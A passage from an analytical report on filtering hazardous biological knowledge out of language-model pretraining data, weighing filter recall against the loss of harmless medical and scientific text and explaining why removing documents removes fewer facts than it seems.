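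A developer who has used any of these rules can check the resulting threshold by labelling a sample of documents that scored close to it. If one in 500 is hazardous, the threshold implies that a miss is about 500 times as bad as a false positive, and the developer can decide whether that ratio is reasonable.

### How the design of the filter shifts the errors

The balance of errors depends on the filter's design as well as its threshold. A classifier that reviews what a blocklist has flagged can clear those documents but not flag others, so it tends to lower both recall and the false positive rate.

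O'Brien and colleagues trained models with and without this second stage. The proxy knowledge column below shows the average score on two versions of WMDP-Bio. Lower is better, and guessing gives about 25%. General knowledge is the average score on four other tests.

| Filter, used throughout training | Proxy knowledge | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist alone | 29.9% | 55.5% |
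| Blocklist, then classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |

As expected, the second stage appears to have let through a little more proxy knowledge and preserved slightly more general knowledge. But the differences are small, and there is only one model for each design. More than half of the gain in general knowledge also comes from LAMBADA, a reading test on which the group's filtered models scored between 47% and 54%.

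Chen and colleagues had less success with a second stage. They followed their fine-tuned classifier with a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had done best on their synthetic test documents (an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.94 for the fine-tuned classifier). Models trained on the filtered text did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. If Sonnet cleared many hazardous documents that the classifier had flagged, that would explain why filtering didn't lower the scores. It wouldn't explain why they rose, but the rise could be chance.

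If a filter removes a whole document whenever it flags any chunk, longer documents are more likely to be removed by mistake. With a false positive rate of 0.5% per chunk, and assuming that errors in different chunks are independent, the false positive rate for a harmless document of *n* chunks is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

| Chunks in the document | Chance of removing a harmless document |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
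| 2 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 39% |

How much this matters depends on the size of the chunks. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier reads 8,192 tokens at a time, so 20 chunks would be the length of a book, and many research papers would fit into one or two. Older classifiers such as BERT read only 512 tokens, so 20 chunks is about the length of a paper. Errors within a document are unlikely to be independent, since a textbook that triggers one false positive will probably trigger several. That makes the average rate for long documents lower than in the table, but concentrates the losses in technical works.

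Keeping the false positive rate at 0.5% for a document of 20 chunks would require a rate of about 0.025% per chunk. A developer could achieve this by raising the threshold for longer documents, but the filter would then miss more short hazardous passages in them.

Filtering only part of the training run also lowers recall. If filtering starts 40% of the way through, the model has already trained on every hazardous document in the first 40%, so recall over the whole run can't exceed about 60%. Rathi and Radford found that a delay of this length made their token filter roughly ten times less effective.

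### Removing tokens instead of documents

A developer can remove a single hazardous passage from a long document instead of discarding the whole document. *FLUX* (2026) reports a similar choice in quality filtering, where the aim is to remove noise. It replaced a standard rule, which discards every document containing a word on a list of bad words, with one that cuts only the offending lines, and it also added a new quality filter. The result was the first version of the dataset to beat both existing datasets used for comparison. Versions that rejected whole documents had at best matched them. This supports the idea that smaller cuts preserve more useful text, but the study did not test whether they also remove unwanted knowledge.

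To test both sides of the trade-off, Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters on text filtered by a token classifier or a document classifier, using thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They measured each model's loss (its prediction error) on medical papers and on biology papers. A good filter raises the medical loss while keeping the biology loss low. At the same medical loss, token filtering gave a lower biology loss than document filtering.

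The distribution of medical text helps to explain the result. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, and 37% of them had more than a tenth of their tokens classed as medical. The document classifier labelled 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter therefore discards about as much non-medical text as medical text, and leaves medical sentences scattered through the documents it keeps.

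The document classifier had a higher F1 score (0.941) than the token classifier (0.894). Each score measures how well a classifier sorts its own units, so comparing the scores can't show whether it is better to remove documents or tokens.

Token filtering may have less of an advantage over document filtering for weapons. Passing references to illness are common on educational web pages, while detailed hazardous knowledge may be concentrated in documents that are mostly about it. Token labels are also harder to obtain than document labels, though this may not be a serious obstacle. When Rathi and Radford trained token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents, the filters were only slightly less effective.

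### Very high recall with larger models

Rathi and Radford argue that developers with enough computing power can make up for a poor classifier by setting a very low threshold. They also randomly flipped some of their best classifier's labels to see how errors affect filtering. Even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective when the rate was low, but further errors made little difference when it was high.

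They then trained a series of models of up to 521 million parameters with increasingly aggressive token filters. An aggressive filter removes nearly all of the medical text and most of the rest. Large models need fewer examples to learn a subject, so they can still learn the harmless subjects from what is left. In the experiments, more aggressive filtering brought sufficiently large models closer to the ideal of high loss on medical text and low loss on everything else.

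The argument is that C_FP falls as models grow, because a larger model loses less from each harmless document the filter removes. Under the cost rule, the threshold should then fall too.

More aggressive filters also made the models worse overall. Rathi and Radford claim that scale can make up for this, but they extrapolate from fairly small models and assume a developer who can increase model size indefinitely. A developer with a fixed budget has to accept a less capable model or find more harmless text to replace what the filter removed.

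Rathi and Radford also suggest that filtering could become less effective again at larger scales, because very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. That would raise C_FN and give another reason to lower the threshold. However, lowering the threshold catches few of the hazardous documents that the classifier scores close to zero.

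## The medical and scientific text that filters remove by mistake

Lowering a filter's threshold to catch more hazardous text also removes more harmless text, much of it medical or scientific. The blocklist used by O'Brien and colleagues flagged 34.5 million pretraining documents, and if Llama's labels are right, about 30 million of them contained no proxy knowledge.

### What the filter removed

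The annealing data has 89 million documents. The blocklist alone removed 9.36% of them. Adding the classifier at the very low threshold of 0.0105 reduced this to 4.96%, or about 4.4 million documents. Most of the removed documents came from web pages and Semantic Scholar, a collection of scientific papers. O'Brien and colleagues print two randomly chosen examples from each of six sources in this data.

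| Source | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scholar | A review of whether infections help cause Crohn's disease | A study of small RNA molecules in the blood of hepatitis B patients |
| Web pages | An article on immune cells and lung transplant rejection | A report on oil prices during the Omicron wave |
| Wikipedia | A 2020 college basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short | An article on combining antibiotics |
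| StackExchange (questions and answers) | A question about sequencing RNA from single cells | A question about protecting software from reverse engineering |
| FLAN (practice tasks for language models) | French translation exercises, one of them on drought monitoring | A news article on deadly viruses, to be summarised |
| Camel (science questions and answers) | Protein levels and the progression of prostate cancer | Making amoxicillin work against resistant bacteria |

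The blocklist flagged all twelve examples in the table, and the classifier then scored them all above the threshold. Four have nothing to do with biology. The table includes two examples from each source, which gives StackExchange as much weight as Semantic Scholar even though Semantic Scholar lost far more documents, so the off-topic share of all removed documents may not be a third. The first four examples represent most of the removed text, and three of them are about human disease.

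O'Brien and colleagues also looked through more of the removed documents in what they call a "modest qualitative study". The removed papers were commonly on biomedicine, public health and virology. Most of the StackExchange removals were probably mistakes. Most of the documents removed from Camel contained biology related to the target. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure error rates on the corpus, and they withheld the removed pretraining text as a precaution.

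They conclude that their filters "likely have high false-positive rates". As this report defines it, the false positive rate on the pretraining corpus can't be much above 8.4%, because the blocklist removed only that share of all documents. The filters' precision, however, is clearly low.

A filter can have an average false-positive rate of 8% and a very high rate in one field. Suppose that 5% of the corpus, about 20 million documents, is harmless biomedical text, and that half of the 30 million harmless documents removed came from it. The filter would then have removed about three-quarters of the harmless biomedical text and only 4% of everything else. Both assumptions are invented, and nobody has published the real figures.

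### Why harmless documents look hazardous

Filters remove medical and scientific text by mistake mainly because it shares vocabulary with hazardous research. A random sample of 100 blocklist terms includes "bioinformatics", "memory B cells", "inactivated vaccine" and "immunosuppressive therapies", any of which could appear in a paper on cancer or vaccination. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a term could stay on the list if proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, so general biology papers could account for up to 60%. Llama also checked each term for relevance to biological risk, but it assessed the terms in isolation, without the context of how ordinary medical papers use them.

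The pandemic spread some of this vocabulary to pages on unrelated subjects. "Coronaviruses" is on the list, and O'Brien and colleagues found that non-technical writing about the economic and social effects of COVID-19 was a common source of false positives. These mistakes are numerous but do little harm, and a count of false positives gives them the same weight as more serious ones. A model loses almost nothing if its training data omits an article about a basketball tournament that stopped after one day, whereas a review of the causes of Crohn's disease may contain knowledge that few other documents repeat.

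Non-English text is another likely cause. FLAN, which supplied about a third of the annealing documents, contains many translation exercises, but the classifier was trained only on English text, so its scores for other languages may be unreliable. The problem was probably small in the pretraining text, which was almost entirely English, but a developer filtering a multilingual corpus would face it throughout the corpus.

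Long documents are also more likely to be removed by mistake, because they have more chances to use two blocklist terms. Suppose that harmless text uses a term once every 10,000 words on average, at random. A page of 1,000 words has about a 0.5% chance of containing two or more, and a text of 10,000 words has a 26% chance, so a text ten times as long is more than 50 times as likely to be flagged. Removing a whole document because one chunk scored too high adds to the effect.

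### The uneven losses from an earlier blocklist

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) audits a much cruder blocklist more thoroughly. The blocklist was used to filter C4, a web corpus used to train several large models. C4's creators removed every document containing even one word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

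Dodge and colleagues published the corpus with and without this step. The blocklist reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of 7.6%. It removed 21% of the tokens, reducing them from 198 billion to 156 billion, because the removed documents were longer, averaging about 1,400 tokens compared with about 430 for the kept ones. The 8.42% that O'Brien and colleagues report is also a share of documents, so their blocklist may have removed a considerably larger share of the text.

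Dodge and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 documents that the list had excluded and used an algorithm to sort them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, health, law or politics.

The list also affected some groups of writers far more than others. Dodge and colleagues used a model trained on tweets to estimate the dialect of each document:

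| Most likely dialect | Share of documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

These are removal rates, not false positive rates, since some of the removed documents were presumably what the list was meant to catch. But the list also removed harmless text. In a small sample of removed documents that mentioned the word "gay", 36% were neither offensive nor sexual. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to build web corpora.

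A hazard filter has a stronger reason to accept false positives, and its wrongful removals probably vary more by academic field than by dialect. The audit's method would still transfer well. A developer could cluster the removed documents without deciding which are hazardous, and could publish the share removed from immunology or veterinary medicine without releasing any of the text.

### Benchmark scores after filtering

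O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering on benign knowledge partly with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects from law to virology. Random guessing would score about 25%.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44.92% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 43.21% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist, then classifier | 44.82% |
| Blocklist, then classifier | Blocklist, then classifier | 43.91% |
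| Blocklist, then classifier | Blocklist | 43.16% |

The strong filter, in the second row, lowered the score by 1.71 percentage points, or about 9% of the unfiltered model's margin above guessing. The main weak filter, in the third row, lowered it by only 0.10 points, although it differs from the strong filter only in the annealing data.

Scores don't simply fall as false positives rise. The model with the classifier in both stages lost the least text but scored almost a point below the main weakly filtered model. The best two filtered models both used the classifier in annealing, where the text is more scientific and more like an exam. That could explain their scores, but there is only one model for each combination, and the scores seem to vary. In another experiment in the same paper, the unfiltered model and the main weakly filtered one scored 45.70% and 44.74% before any extra training.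 By those figures, the weak filter lowered the score by about one point instead of a tenth of a point.

Chen and colleagues found that performance in chemistry and biology fell most when they set the threshold too aggressively. The threshold they chose caused no significant drop on any harmless test, but the mathematics results were noisy, and filtering helped at some thresholds and hurt at others.

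A finding of no significant drop does not rule out a real loss, because the chemistry and biology questions are only a small part of MMLU, and a test with few questions can miss one. The choice of questions may also make the filter look better than it is. Chen and colleagues compared classifiers using Claude's answers to MMLU chemistry and biology questions as the harmless examples, and later used MMLU questions on the same subjects to see what the filtered model had lost. A classifier that rarely removes textbook answers may still remove specialised research.

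### Replacement text and specialised knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues replaced the text they removed with repeats of documents they had kept, while Chen and colleagues used new documents. If the documents that the strong filter removed were of average length, the model saw about one in eleven of the remaining documents twice, and more if they were longer. The benchmarks therefore measure the combined effect of removing some text and adding other text.

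This is a fair test for a developer who has spare data and cares about general ability, but it is less informative about medicine. If a filter removes immunology papers and the developer adds general web pages, the model may get better at commonsense questions and worse at immunology. An average over many subjects will then show little change.

Rathi and Radford provide the clearest evidence that general tests can miss a loss of this kind, because they removed medical text on purpose. Their largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around the level of guessing on an exam for entry to medical training in India and one for a medical licence in the United States. With token filtering, their answers to common health questions were also ten times less likely to be correct, as judged by another language model. Yet the models showed no noticeable loss on MMLU questions in biology,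 other sciences or non-scientific subjects, and no major loss in following everyday instructions.

A weapons filter removes much less medical text than that, so it should do far less harm. But the tests that O'Brien and colleagues ran are poorly suited to detecting that harm. They split MMLU into 53 subjects that they treated as unrelated to biology and a set covering high-school and college biology. They left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap with WMDP-Bio. That is reasonable for measuring unrelated knowledge, but it excludes two of the subjects in which false positives are most likely. Anatomy, clinical knowledge and two medical exams remain among the 53, but their scores are averaged with those for subjects such as law, history and philosophy, which makes a drop in medical knowledge harder to see.

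The overall score doesn't show where a loss occurred either. Rathi and Radford count six of MMLU's 57 subjects as medical. If all subjects had equal weight, a ten-point drop in each of those six would lower the average by about one point. The strong filter's 1.71-point drop could therefore reflect a slight loss in every subject, or a 16-point loss in each medical subject and none elsewhere.

It is also hard to measure the loss of specialised knowledge in small models, because they have little of it to begin with. Rathi and Radford had to train on educational web pages because even their largest models did badly on medical tests after training on ordinary web pages. Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model scored only 33.7% on the weapons questions, so it probably knew little advanced biology either.

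### A larger loss in larger models

Rathi and Radford argue that larger models need fewer examples to learn a harmless subject, so false positives would do less harm as models grow. A study of protein models suggests that this holds only for subjects the filter leaves mostly intact. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, much as a language model predicts missing words. They trained some on all available proteins and others on datasets that excluded either all viral proteins or narrower groups, such as proteins from viruses that infect humans.

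In one test, models predicted how mutations affect a protein and were scored on how well their rankings matched laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models but by only 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. On non-viral proteins, both groups' scores rose by about 0.23. Filtering therefore preserved the benefit of scale for non-viral proteins but removed most of it for viral proteins, where the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size.

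The researchers removed these proteins deliberately, so the loss is not a false positive in the usual sense. It does show what else a model can lose when a filter is much broader than the hazard. Most of the damage to the models' ability to predict missing parts of sequences was on proteins from viruses that infect humans but are not on the researchers' list of pathogens of concern. For the largest model trained without viral proteins, about 78% of the damage was on one family, the retroviruses, which includes HIV. The unfiltered models predicted this family best, so performance on it had the most room to drop. Maiwald and colleagues did not train a model with only the pathogens of concern removed, so it isn't known how much of this damage a narrower filter would have avoided.

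Work on text could usefully follow the statistical approach of Maiwald and colleagues. They chose a margin of 0.02 nats (a unit of prediction error) and tested whether the change on non-viral proteins was reliably smaller than that. It was, and the measured changes were within 0.008 nats, compared with losses of 0.36 to 0.44 nats on viral proteins in one of the larger models. This kind of test shows how large a loss can be ruled out, which a report of no significant loss does not. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to text, because protein sequences differ from prose and a language model can pick up medical facts from many kinds of document.

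### Health scores without a comparison

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports the best health results from a model with a weapons filter. OpenAI used the filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, from the training text for these two open-weight models. It then tested the models on HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with patients and professionals.

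| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 57.6% | 42.5% |
| HealthBench Hard | 30.0% | 10.8% |
| HealthBench Consensus | 89.9% | 82.6% |

The larger model came close to o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on the first two tests, and did much better than GPT-4o. So a weapons filter doesn't prevent a model from giving health advice that is good by the standards of 2025.

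The scores can't show whether the filter made the advice worse, because OpenAI reports no results for a version of the model trained without it. Comparing the model with GPT-4o doesn't help, since GPT-4o was trained with the same filters. Letting gpt-oss-120b reason for longer raised its score on the hard conversations from 22.8% to 30.0%, and an effect that large could easily hide a loss of a point or two from filtering. HealthBench also tests only conversations about health, so a model could score well on it and still give worse answers about how a particular virus evades the immune system.

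Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report a dedicated clinical benchmark for their pairs of filtered and unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues released their models, so other researchers could run one with little compute. Low scores would be hard to interpret in models that small, but a clear gap between the filtered and unfiltered models would be the first direct measurement of how much a weapons filter reduces a model's medical ability.

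### Ways to lose less harmless text

A second stage of review has the most evidence behind it. At a threshold of 0.0105, the classifier cleared about 47% of the documents that the blocklist had flagged in the annealing data. At a threshold of 0.5, it would have cleared about 78%. At the lower threshold, the classifier often disagreed with the blocklist about StackExchange posts, so it cleared many programming questions. But it mostly agreed with the blocklist about scientific papers, which suggests that it cleared few medical papers, where a second review matters most.

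A higher threshold would spare more of those papers but lower recall. A better classifier, perhaps one trained on more clinical papers labelled harmless, could spare them with less loss of recall. O'Brien and colleagues regard precision as an engineering problem that developers can solve. But Chen and colleagues' second stage failed, which shows that a reviewer that does well on synthetic documents may not improve the filter.

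An allowlist, which exempts sources or subjects that almost never contain the hazard, would take less work. None of the three studies of filtered language models reports testing one. The published examples suggest that it would work for programming forums and sports pages, but StackExchange supplied less than 3% of the annealing documents, and losing a few sports pages does little damage. Exempting medical journals would save much more useful text, but O'Brien and colleagues expect those journals to contain much of the proxy knowledge. An allowlist by source would therefore mainly prevent mistakes that do little damage. An allowlist by subject, such as clinical trials or hospital guidelines, might do better if the developer could identify the subject reliably.

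Developers can also replace removed text with harmless text from the same field. In the annealing data for the main weak filter, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, to keep the amount of scientific text similar. That model scored 1.6 points higher on MMLU than the one with the strong filter. The two models differed in both the replacements and the second-stage review, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. Researchers could do so by training a third model with the weak filter and general web pages as the replacements.

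Even good replacements restore only the amount of biomedical text, not the particular facts that the filter removed. A model won't learn about hepatitis B from more cardiology papers. Letting a classifier approve documents that a blocklist has flagged also carries a risk, because these documents are more likely than most to be hazardous, and any hazardous ones it wrongly approves stay in the training data.

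A developer can instead accept the loss and supply the knowledge later. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer biology questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. They suggest that a company with private model weights could connect its model to a database of sensitive research for trusted users only. A hospital or vaccine laboratory would then regain much of what the filter removed. With open weights, the developer can't choose who gets this help. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest model's lost ability to predict viral sequences by fine-tuning it on the removed proteins, for an estimated $47 to $79 in computing costs. Both a legitimate laboratory and an attacker with the data could afford that.

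## Why removing documents removes less knowledge than it seems

A hazard filter with 99% recall can leave nearly every hazardous fact in the corpus. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes, but a fact that appears in 500 documents stays in the corpus if the filter misses just one of them. Fact recall, the share of hazardous facts that no remaining document states, can be far lower than document recall or, less often, as high. The difference depends on how many documents state each fact and which ones the filter misses.

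### From documents to facts

Suppose that *k* documents state a fact and that the filter catches each with probability *r*, independently of the others. Then:

chance that the fact disappears = *r*ᵏ

Fact recall is the average of this chance over all the hazardous facts.

| Documents stating the fact | 98% recall | 99% recall | 99.9% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 99% |
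| 100 | 13% | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.004% | 0.7% | 61% |

If 500 documents contain a fact, a filter with 99% recall misses five of them on average. To have a 95% chance of removing all 500, the filter would need 99.99% recall.

In the running example, the filter has a recall of 98% and misses 8,000 of 400,000 hazardous documents. If those 400,000 documents covered 2,000 facts, with 200 documents for each, an average of four documents per fact would remain, and only about 35 facts would disappear. Most real documents state several facts and count toward each one, so *k*, the number of documents that state a given fact, is larger.

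Some statements also appear in documents that are harmless as a whole. Rathi and Radford conclude from their experiments that models can learn a capability from short passages inside documents. A labeller may reasonably class a long article with one hazardous paragraph as harmless. A filter could therefore remove every document labelled hazardous and still leave some of the facts, which would lower fact recall but not recall.

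One surviving statement may be too few to teach a model the fact. If the model needs at least *m*, the formula becomes:

chance that too few statements survive = P(X < *m*), where X follows a binomial distribution with *k* trials and success probability 1 − *r*

The table gives this chance at 99% recall.

| Documents stating the fact | Model needs 1 | Model needs 5 | Model needs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
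| 10 | 90% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.7% | almost 100% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 44% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 3% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The value of *m*, the number of statements a model needs to learn a fact, matters most for facts that appear in a few hundred documents. The same filter removes almost none of these facts if one statement is enough, and nearly all of them if the model needs ten.

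### Misses that cluster

Both formulas assume that misses are independent, which is unrealistic. A blocklist like that of O'Brien and colleagues tends to miss explanations in everyday language, so its misses probably cluster by wording, and therefore by format and source. Nobody has measured how strongly they cluster.

Clustering can raise or lower fact recall. Suppose there are 100 hazardous facts with 100 documents each, and three filters that each have 98% recall on documents. Each filter leaves about 200 of the 10,000 documents.

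| Where the misses fall | Facts with no surviving statement | Facts with fewer than five |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 13 | 95 |
| On every document about two of the facts | 98 | 98 |
| On two forum posts about each fact | 0 | 100 |

If the filter fails on a topic, perhaps because the blocklist lacks its vocabulary, two facts survive intact and the other 98 disappear. If it fails on a format, every fact survives in a few places. The ranking of the three filters also depends on *m*, the number of statements a model needs to learn a fact. The filter that misses forum posts is the worst of the three if one statement is enough, and the best if a model needs five.

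In general, for the same average catch rate, fact recall is higher when the rate varies between facts and lower when it varies between documents about the same fact. With 100 documents per fact and an average catch rate of 99%, fact recall is 37% if the filter has the same chance of catching every document. If it catches every document about half of the facts and has a 98% chance of catching each document about the others, fact recall is 57%. If it catches 99 of the documents about each fact and always misses the hundredth, fact recall is zero. Real filters probably vary in both ways, so a developer can't work out fact recall from the average catch rate alone.

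### How often facts recur

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, for example, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Questions in TriviaQA, a standard quiz collection, often concern knowledge that appears 100 to 100,000 times by this measure. These counts are overestimates. When the researchers read a sample of 300 matched documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

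Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. People did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that the model's low accuracy on them does not come from the questions being harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, then trained another after deleting every matched document for 100 questions from each frequency band. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many documents and changed little on those that had few, which both models answered poorly. The deletion removed about 30% of C4, which indicates how much text a developer might lose by trying to remove every trace of common facts.

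Later studies with better counts found the same pattern. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models on Wikipedia and counted the sentences that mention both halves of a fact. The models scored 26–33% on facts with fewer than 1,024 matches and 79–89% on the rest. The researchers also fitted a curve to the results:

chance of a correct answer = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + *x*)^α

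Here *x* is the number of matching sentences and α measures how efficiently a model learns. For the best model, α is 0.12, which gives a 62% chance at 1,000 sentences, 34% at 10 and 12% at zero. By this curve, a filter that removed 99% of the sentences about a common fact would leave nearly half of the improvement from those sentences. The estimate is rough because it comes from comparing different facts instead of filtering the same one, and the curve seems to understate accuracy on the most common facts.

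*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) tested several predictors of whether a model with one billion parameters would answer correctly. The number of text chunks that mention the subject and the answer together was a better predictor than the number that mention either alone or the subject's popularity on Wikipedia. Between saved versions, the model learned about 8% of the facts that had appeared in only one to ten chunks during that interval, and it also forgot some very common facts.

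The two studies disagree about which facts larger models do better on. Christoph and colleagues found that larger models did better on rare facts but no better on common ones, while Gottesman and colleagues found the reverse. This may be because the first group asked models to rank possible answers and the second asked them to produce one. A model might rank a weakly learned fact correctly without being able to recall it. The disagreement matters for filtering because the few documents a filter misses would become more dangerous with scale only if larger models are better at learning rare facts.

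Documents also use different names for the same thing. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rises with how often a particular name appears and, usually more strongly, with how often the thing appears under any name. Removing documents that use a technical name may therefore leave much of the knowledge in documents that use a common name.

Frequencies are also very uneven. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training corpus of an open model, OLMo-2-13B. A few, such as the United States and France, appear very often, and most appear far less often. If hazardous facts follow a similar pattern, recall mostly measures how well a filter catches documents about the common ones. Suppose 90 facts appear in 10 documents each and 10 facts appear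 in 1,000 each. A filter that caught every document about the 10 common facts and none about the others would have a recall of 92% and a fact recall of 10%.

None of these studies counted hazardous facts. Quiz questions favour famous people and places, and a specialised laboratory fact probably appears in far fewer documents than Dante's birthplace. If most hazardous facts appear in about ten documents each, a filter with 99% recall would completely remove around 90% of those facts, but it would remove few if they appear in hundreds.

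### What removing duplicates does to the counts

Many documents that state the same fact are copies of one another. *LLM360 K2* (2025) explains that sites share templates, people repost popular articles, and crawlers collect the same page repeatedly. Developers usually remove some of these copies before training, either by matching identical text or by using a method such as MinHash to detect documents that share many phrases.

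Exact copies break the assumption of independence, because a filter gives identical text identical scores. Suppose 500 documents state a fact, but they are ten copies each of 50 different texts. A filter with 99% recall has a 61% chance of removing every statement of the fact (0.99⁵⁰), compared with 0.7% for 500 independent texts. But if it misses one text, all ten copies remain. Removing exact duplicates reduces those ten copies to one but doesn't improve fact recall, because the chance of removing all 50 texts is still 61%.

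Filtering is less predictable for near-duplicates than for exact copies. A shortened copy of an article might contain only one blocklist term and stay in the training data, while the full version contains several and goes to the classifier. The shortened copy may teach the model almost as much. According to *Merlin* (2026), earlier research found that near-duplicates add to memorisation at about 0.8 times the rate of exact copies.

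Deduplication also leaves many copies in place. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains that most pipelines compare whole documents, which can miss a passage that appears inside two otherwise different pages. Developers who process each part (shard) of a corpus separately also miss copies that are in different shards. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), for example, selected documents about manufacturing from FineWeb, a web corpus whose creators had deduplicated each crawl separately. Removing near-duplicates and documents with very similar meanings then cut the selection by about 80%, to 4.5 million documents.

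Some developers deliberately keep or restore duplicate documents. The *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) notes that removing too many duplicates can make a model worse, probably because people copy good documents more often. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes keeping one document from each group of near-duplicates, recording the group's size, and later taking that size into account when repeating documents. *K2-V2* (2025) recommends repeating documents according to quality, and suggests the number of years a page stays online as one indicator of quality. Under either scheme, a model could train many times on a hazardous page that the filter missed. A developer should therefore count both the distinct hazardous texts that survive filtering and how often each one appears in training.

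### Facts that the model works out

A model might infer a fact that isn't stated in any of the documents left in its training data. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) raise this possibility for hazardous knowledge in *Connecting the Dots*, since descriptions of standard laboratory methods could contain hints about a fact that a developer has removed. In one of several harmless tests of the idea, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements of the distance or direction between "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. None of the statements named the city, but the model could often identify it as Paris and answer questions about its country and food without writing out any reasoning.

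GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four puzzles both were tested on. But the researchers call the ability unreliable, especially for smaller models and complex patterns, and GPT-3.5 never learned some of the mathematical functions they tried. The fine-tuning data also consisted of thousands of hints about a few hidden facts, whereas in a pretraining corpus the hints would be scattered through billions of unrelated sentences.

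*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) suggests a further limit. This newer study repeated the city and function puzzles on Google's Gemma 3 12B. Fine-tuning a single layer of the model often worked, but fine-tuning every layer almost completely failed. When fine-tuning worked, it had mostly added one fixed direction to the model's internal activity, which pushed the model toward a concept it already had. Gemma's pretraining data had covered Paris, so fine-tuning only had to connect the code name to it. A model trained on filtered text might have no concept of the hazard to connect the hints to, though neither study tested this.

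Models can also fail to combine two facts they have learned. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on invented facts of the form "A leads to B" and "B leads to C". The models learned all the individual facts. They could combine two of them if the second had appeared in other combinations during training, but stayed near chance if it had appeared only on its own. Passing the information through the same layers twice substantially improved the results. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports a similar experiment, in which a standard model answered almost no questions whose linking fact had not appeared in combinations during training. A specially designed model answered nearly all of them when trained to predict only the answers. When it was trained to predict every word, as language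 models normally are, its accuracy rose and then declined.

These failures occur when a model answers without writing out intermediate steps. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that large models reliably work out most unstated relationships when the prompt contains the facts. A model that can't combine two facts in a direct answer may therefore be able to do so if it can recall them and write them down first.

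Research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, offers a stricter definition of removal. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) counts a fact as deeply unlearned only if it can't be deduced from the facts the model retains. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of Brookfield Place, an office complex in Toronto. After unlearning, the model no longer reliably linked the complex to its architects. But it still linked the architects to a property company and the company to the complex, and another language model could infer the missing fact from those two links. A strict version of fact recall would likewise not count a hazardous fact as removed if it follows easily from statements in the kept documents.

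### Capabilities that need many facts

A hazardous capability may require many facts together, in which case losing a few could be enough to break it. If it needs *n* facts, each with *k* documents, and the filter's misses are independent, then:

chance that every fact survives = (1 − *r*ᵏ)ⁿ

At 99% recall, this gives:

| Documents stating each fact | 1 fact | 5 facts | 20 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
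| 10 | 10% | 0.0008% | almost 0% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 500 | 99% | 97% | 88% |

In the middle row, a fact recall of only 37% makes it very unlikely that all 20 facts survive. The same is true of a mixture of common and rare facts. If 19 of the 20 appear in 500 documents each and the last in only 10, the chance that all survive is about 8%, mostly because of the rare one. A filter could therefore be useful even if it removed only a minority of the facts.

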